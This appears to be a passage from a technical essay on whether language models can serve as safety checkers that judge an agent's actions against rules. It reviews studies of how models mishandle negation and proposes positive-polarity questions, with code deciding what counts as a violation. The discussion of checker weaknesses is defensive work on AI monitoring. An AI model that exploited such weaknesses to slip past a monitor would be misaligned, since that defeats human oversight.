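Open-source models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time, which seems to be strong evidence against using a language model as the checker. The figure comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford his daughter's surgery, and the proposal is either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

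The 77% comes from four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and it counts every disagreement with "should not" as an endorsement of the act. These models agreed with "should" in 24% of cases and, by implication, with "should not" in 23%. They mostly disagreed with both, which suggests that the "not" had little effect on their answers, rather than that they endorsed robbery. The 100% figure for compound negation comes from sentences that also change the goal and add a condition, so it doesn't measure the effect of negation alone.

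Two people also coded a sample of 198 answers from all the models. The simple count had classed 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 were not, and 25 of those 39 opposed the act. Among the small models' answers in the sample, 31.8% gave reasons that contradicted the stated decision. A program that reads only the decision could therefore record the opposite of what the reasons support.

Larger commercial models were more consistent. By the same count, endorsement under simple negation rose from 25% to 34% for American models and fell from 37% to 21% for Chinese ones. Across all four wordings of a dilemma, the endorsement rate shifted by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It shifted by 20 points for a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers and 47 for one that doesn't, so letting a checker reason first may help.

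Elkins and Chun point out that they tested opinions about dilemmas, not compliance with operational rules. Unlike a dilemma, the question of whether an action breaks the rule "do not enter the lava" has an agreed answer. Their results therefore can't predict a checker's error rate on safety rules.

Newer models still sometimes get "not" wrong when the answer is clear. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that again answers "Madrid" has ignored the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Neither is its developer's strongest model. People also rarely ask such questions, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. A checker has a different task, because it compares a rule with an event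 instead of naming an alternative.

The models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues found that, inside the open models, negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, but sometimes too little to change the outcome. This resembles CLIP's weak polarity signal. The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B to exaggerate the change that "not" already causes, especially for confident answers. On five question sets not used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, while the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. They did not test the method on safety rules.

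Other tests cover related skills. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that negation made reasoning about obligations and permissions particularly hard for models. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain others, and compliance dropped to 72.2% with reasoning switched off. That test measures whether a model can obey a prohibition, not whether it can recognise that someone else has broken one.

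A designer can reduce how much negation the checker has to handle by combining both practices. The language model answers a positive question, such as "Did the agent enter the lava?", and ordinary program code decides whether "yes" means a violation. Sammani and colleagues' image judge works this way, although they used it only to evaluate retrieval. The designer could also have the model answer whether the agent stayed out of the lava, and send contradictory answers to a person. Elkins and Chun recommend a similar comparison of both polarities, but they have not yet tested whether it prevents errors.
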